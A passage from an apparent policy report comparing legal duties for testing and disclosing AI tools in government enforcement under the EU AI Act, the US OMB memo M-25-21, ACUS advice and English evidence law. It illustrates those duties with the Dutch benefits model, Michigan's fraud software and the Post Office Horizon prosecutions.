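| Trigger for material changes | New legal process when an update in effect amends the rule that a system applies | Little effect, because officials used the tool once |
| Deference to audit | Judges defer to an agency that has audited its tool to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy | No deference, because nobody had audited the tool |

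The dossier seems the easiest to justify, because it would have spared the plaintiffs months of argument over missing documents. It would also weaken the incentive to say little about a tool, since the duty would apply whether or not anyone objected. But a court can't notice that a dossier is missing unless it knows the tool exists.

The trigger would be hard to apply to a commercial chatbot because a vendor can update its model without telling customers. An agency might notice only when the chatbot rated the same complaint differently from one week to the next. Agencies could keep a few hundred test cases, rerun them regularly and treat a large shift in the answers as a change that needs explaining.

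Deference to audit is close to what Coglianese and Lehr recommend, except that the judge would look for evidence of testing instead of trusting the agency's expertise. Caputo argues that it would reduce paperwork because an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions. But a tool that was right 95% of the time in an audit would still give one person in 20 a wrong result, and the audit would not give those people a reason for the decisions in their cases.

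## Legal duties to check that a tool works

Caputo wants US judges to reward agencies that audit their AI tools, but some rules already require agencies to test a tool before they rely on it. The most detailed are in the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. A White House memorandum sets shorter rules for US federal agencies. Both leave out many AI tools used in enforcement, and the main EU duties do not start until December 2027.

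### Which enforcement tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act divides its strictest duties, which concern "high-risk" systems, between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider as the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the deployer as the party that uses it. An agency that builds its own tool is both.

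For most enforcement work, an annex to the EU AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, the list includes systems that help authorities decide whether to grant, cut or reclaim a benefit, and whether recipients are entitled to it. The list also covers police tools that assess a person's risk of offending, judge the reliability of evidence or profile people to find suspects, as well as systems that recognise people at a distance. The Act separately bans most live facial recognition by police in public places.

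The exclusions from the high-risk list are wide. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), put out for consultation in May 2026, proposes how to interpret the list. Several listed uses concern only the assessment of "natural persons", meaning human beings, so they do not cover a tool that assesses only companies. Recital 59 in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems that tax and customs authorities use specifically for administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category. The draft guidelines give the example of software that helps customs officers judge whether goods break safety or environmental rules. They also exclude tools for pursuing administrative offences and tools that predict where crime will occur without profiling individuals.

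The exclusion for tax authorities depends on a tool's purpose, not on who runs it. The Dutch tax administration's childcare benefits model would probably count as high-risk today, because it was meant to find people who might not be entitled to a benefit.

Administrative and criminal work will be hard to separate, because a tax file can begin as a routine check and end in a prosecution. The EU's courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the country's own label, so a fine of four times the debt, like Michigan's, might count as criminal even if the country calls it administrative. Yet the provider has to classify the system by its intended purpose before anyone has used it.

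If EU authorities used the tools described earlier, the Act would probably apply to them as follows.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Yes | Helps judge whether people are entitled to a benefit |
| Police facial recognition | Yes, where the Act allows it | Identifies people at a distance |
| Police software that uses AI to profile possible suspects | Yes | Profiles people to investigate crime |
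| Selection of tax returns for audit | Usually not | Serves an administrative check |
| Search of earnings calls or standard contracts | No | Assesses companies, not people |
| Michigan's unemployment fraud software | Probably not | Applied only rules that people had written |

The last row is the most troubling because the software with the worst error rate in any of these cases would fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Without some such limit, the Act would cover every payroll program.

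Excluding tax audits is easier to defend, since an audit does less harm than an arrest. But a European tax authority with a racial disparity like the one at the IRS would have no duty under the high-risk rules to look for it, though data protection and equality law would still apply.

The draft guidelines are stricter about human review. An agency cannot take a tool off the list by having an official check its output. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

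The EU postponed the start of the high-risk duties for uses on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Systems already in use are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explained in *High risk AI systems* before the postponement. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and the original Act gave them until August 2030. An agency could therefore run an old, untested model for several more years.

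### What vendors must disclose

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, known risks to people's rights, and the human oversight the system needs. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and information about its training data.

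That would have helped South Wales Police, which had no error rates by race or sex from its vendor. But the article gives deployers no right to see the training data or the code, and much depends on who decides what is appropriate. Providers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a vendor whose system has no such ability could have little to describe, although it would still have to meet the general requirement that users can interpret the output.

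Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum. Even an accurate figure can mislead an agency whose cases differ from the vendor's. For example, a vendor might test its tool on 500 known violators and 500 law-abiding firms, catch 90% of the violators and wrongly flag 5% of the others. That gives 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of flags are right. Among the million firms in the earlier example, where only 1% are violators, about 15% of the same tool's flags would be right. An agency that relied on the 95% figure would mostly investigate law-abiding firms.

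An agency can correct for this if it knows roughly how common violations are and the vendor discloses the catch rate and the false positive rate separately. Random audits are the best way to estimate how common violations are.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. It is less clear whether this duty covers a model like the SEC's, which staff could retrain occasionally on cases the model itself had picked.

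### What the agency must do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming this bias in legislation in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness is a modest goal, because someone can know about the tendency and still follow a wrong score when nothing in the file contradicts it.

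For systems that recognise people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly accepts one false match in ten and they judge independently, one false match in 100 gets past both. The real benefit will be smaller, because a pair of faces that fools one officer is likely to fool another. The police are the main users of such systems, but EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police and border authorities.

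Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. An agency must:

- follow the vendor's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights;
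- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Public authorities may not use a high-risk AI system that is missing from the EU's register of such systems. They generally must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, although different rules apply to the police.

Under these duties, the Dutch benefits office could hardly have claimed to support its officials while withholding the model's scores and reasons from them. The duty to suspend a system is weaker, because an agency that never tests its tool may never have a reason to suspend it.

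Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If Michigan's agency had kept its logs for only that long, it would have lost those for the first 16 months of automated findings by the time the findings stopped. The Act does require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one.

Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific harms it could cause those groups, and what they will do if those harms occur. They send the results to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

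An agency can complete this assessment without running any tests, because Article 27 allows it to rely on the vendor's information about risks and even on an assessment the vendor has already carried out. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may carry out stricter checks, whereas the duties on providers are the same across the EU. If that is right, a country could require its agencies to test their tools, but it would probably have to use contracts rather than legislation to get more information from vendors.

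### What the Act offers the person affected

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". National or EU law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

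The right covers decisions, so someone whom a tool only selects for a check would usually have to wait for the outcome before using it. It also does not cover the reason for a score. A benefit office could explain that a model flagged a claim and that an official then stopped the payment because two payslips were missing. The claimant could then send the payslips, but would not learn whether the model flags some groups more than others. The Dutch AERIUS rule goes further because it covers the data and assumptions behind a program.

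### The White House rules for US agencies

US federal agencies must follow *Memo 25-21* (M-25-21), which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memo. The 2025 memo encourages agencies to adopt AI quickly but requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services.

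The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. For police work, they include identifying suspects, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and matching faces or fingerprints. For benefits, they include detecting fraud and deciding penalties. The list also includes enforcing sanctions and export controls, but not tax audits or inspections of securities firms, so the agencies responsible for those have to apply the general definition of high-impact. An agency could argue that a flag that only opens an inquiry is not a principal basis for a decision. Like the AI Act, the memo excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

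Agencies must test a high-impact tool before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the tool, train its users, provide human oversight, offer people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. If an agency has no access to the code, model or data, it must test in another way. The memo suggests sending the tool queries and studying its answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Sending queries is safer because a vendor that runs the test could tune its tool to the data. The memo warns about this problem elsewhere but only encourages agencies to guard against it.

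The memo does not require agencies to tell people that AI was involved in a decision about them, so even those with a right to appeal may not know to question the tool.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their safeguards, and must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply.

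Under a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, contracts must let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The memo also encourages agencies to require vendors to carry out regular assessments and correct changes in performance. The UNCTAD checklist lacks clauses of this kind.

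### What agencies had done by the deadline

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied, and its *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results.

The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which run some of the most intrusive tools in government, did not reply and had not published updated lists of their AI uses. Homeland Security's tools include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. Both departments may still have had safeguards, since the memo requires agencies to document them first and report them later. Homeland Security was also operating through a partial government shutdown. But nobody outside the department could tell whether it had tested the app or should have stopped using it.

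The Environmental Protection Agency did publish a list. It had reclassified an AI system for managing records as no longer "high-impact", and its one remaining high-impact tool in use did not yet meet all the requirements. The agency said it was still checking its tools and would take any necessary corrective action.

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Safeguards recorded for 90 high-impact tools in use, and four others withdrawn from use or retired |
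| Labor | One high-impact tool, with all safeguards in place |
| NASA | One high-impact tool, with no independent review completed |
| State | No information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact tools |
| Energy | Two tools reclassified as not high-impact |

Reclassifying a tool can be correct. The two tools the Energy Department reclassified were general office assistants, and a records system might not make decisions about people. The process is weak because the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether that work is necessary. Officials must record a decision to exempt a use on the presumed list, but OMB sees the record only if it asks. Agencies are supposed to publish summaries of these decisions.

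Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a tool it did not class as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, expects agencies to use more waivers, and points out that they had known about similar requirements since March 2024, which gave them about two years to prepare.

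### The advice on enforcement tools

*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), Recommendation 2024-5 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), deals directly with enforcement. It has a wider scope than the AI Act or M-25-21 but much less force, because ACUS can only advise. It covers any process that applies "a series of rules or inferences" to produce an output, which would include Michigan's software. It also covers any tool that chooses firms for inspection, whether or not the tool is a principal basis for a later decision.

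Before adopting a tool, agencies should consider whether it will "produce an output that agency decisionmakers can understand and explain", along with efficiency, bias, confidentiality and public perception. An agency that considers the question and concludes that nobody will understand the output could still buy the tool. M-25-21 does not require understandable outputs either, though it encourages agencies to favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible".

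The advice on data is more concrete. Agencies should have quality checks that consider how much a tool depends on complete and truthful data. A completeness check might have found the gaps in the IRS's birth certificate data, but not the problem with Michigan's averaged wages. Agencies should therefore also check the figures a tool calculates before it reaches a result.

ACUS also recommends that when an agency notifies someone of an action in an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it specify whether an algorithmic tool gave it "a meaningful basis" for that action. The agency should also list its enforcement tools on its website, with the sources and nature of their data.

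With this notice, Dutch parents would have known that a model had picked their claims, and under a similar rule in Europe, Michelin would have known about the word search before it sued. Disclosure could also help people evade detection, but stating that a tool was involved reveals much less than describing its data. An agency worried about evasion could therefore give the notice and keep the website entry general. The recommendation allows this because it applies only as far as existing law permits.

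ACUS's main answer to Karanicolas's doubts about human review is to train staff to know a tool's limits and assess its output before relying on it. ACUS does not ask agencies to measure whether trained staff catch more errors. Similarly, it asks agencies to consider how a tool was tested when they assess its risks, but does not suggest a standard the tool should meet or that anyone outside the agency should check the result.

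The recommendation relied partly on a Biden executive order and the memo that implemented it. Both were gone within four months.

### Computers in English criminal courts

In English criminal cases, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, so a prosecutor who relies on a computer record does not have to show that the system works.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to bar computer evidence unless the party relying on it could show that the computer had been operating properly. Prosecutions could fail on this technical point alone. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, as the Post Office had wanted. The repeal took effect in 2000 and left in place of section 69 a presumption that the computer had been operating properly.

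The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, when its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. In those cases it relied on the legal presumption that computers work correctly, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a post on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v The Post Office* that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls.

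Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low, and that once a defendant meets it, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. But a defendant needs some evidence of a fault. In the subpostmasters' cases, that evidence was in error logs they did not hold, and most could offer only their own word that they had not taken the money.

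The presumption also does not account for how cases reach court. Suppose that, among 10,000 branches in a year, one in 500 has a thief and one in 500 has a false shortfall caused by software. The system is right about 99.8% of branches, but in 20 of the roughly 40 that show a shortfall, nobody has stolen anything. Prosecutors see only those 40, so half of the people they accuse would be innocent.

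The presumption that a computer was operating correctly fits statistical tools even less well than it fitted Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software. When accounting software reports a loss that did not occur, something has gone wrong. But a facial recognition system that wrongly matches a few people in every 10,000 may be working as designed. A court could accept that the system was operating correctly and still not know whether a particular match was right. To judge that, it would need the error rate at the threshold the police used, for a list as long as the one they searched and for people like the defendant.

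In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the legal presumption in England and Wales that computers work correctly, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The UK government conceded in a press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. Pressure grew that summer, when the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report. In August, reports emerged that staff had covered up a fault in the courts' own software that had caused evidence to go missing, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The ministry's call for evidence has since closed, but the government does not appear to have replaced the presumption.

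Bringing back section 69 would not be ideal, because it would require a formal statement about every till receipt and phone record. A better rule might depend on the kind of record. Prosecutors could rely on a simple timestamp without proving that the computer worked properly, but would have to disclose known faults and test results for a system whose output is the main evidence of guilt.

### Duties an agency can meet without the vendor's data

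The AI Act, M-25-21, the ACUS advice and the British equality duty that South Wales Police breached call for different measures, and a vendor's secrecy prevents only some of them.

| Duty | Possible without the vendor's code and training data? |
|---|---|
| Test the tool before use (M-25-21) | Yes, with cases whose answers the agency knows |
| Look for bias (equality duty) | Yes, if the test cases include enough people from each group |
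| Monitor the tool in use (Article 26, M-25-21) | Mostly, but the agency may not know when the vendor has changed it |
| Check the input data (Article 26) | Yes for the agency's own records, but not for records the vendor supplies |
| Assess the effect on people's rights (Article 27) | Partly, since the vendor knows of risks that the agency may not |
| Summarise the data behind the tool (M-25-21) | No |
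| Explain the tool's role in a decision (Article 86) | Yes, though not the reason for a score |
| Tell the person investigated that a tool was involved (ACUS) | Yes |

M-25-21 is inconsistent about training data. It allows an agency without access to the data to test a tool from the outside, but the agency's impact assessment must still summarize the data and its fitness for purpose. The agency can write that summary only if the vendor provides the information, so it needs to secure this in the contract.

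An agency can test a tool from outside with a manageable number of cases. If it runs the tool on 1,000 cases that it knows to be innocent and the tool wrongly flags 5% of such cases, the agency should see about 50 flags, give or take 14. It could then estimate the true rate at between about 4% and 7%, which is precise enough to reject a tool whose vendor had promised 1%. Finding 1,000 such cases is harder. Tax authorities have them in their research audits, but a competition authority has no comparable list of industries known to be honest.

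Regulators need to repeat the test after the tool is in use, with cases the vendor has never seen. A fixed set of cases is useful for spotting changes, but it becomes a poor measure of accuracy once the vendor has had a chance to learn the answers.

An agency can also check a random sample of the cases a tool passed over without anything from the vendor. M-25-21 includes such cases in its description of risk, which mentions a system that "silently declines to take an action". But neither the memo nor the articles of the AI Act described here expressly require an agency to look at any of them.
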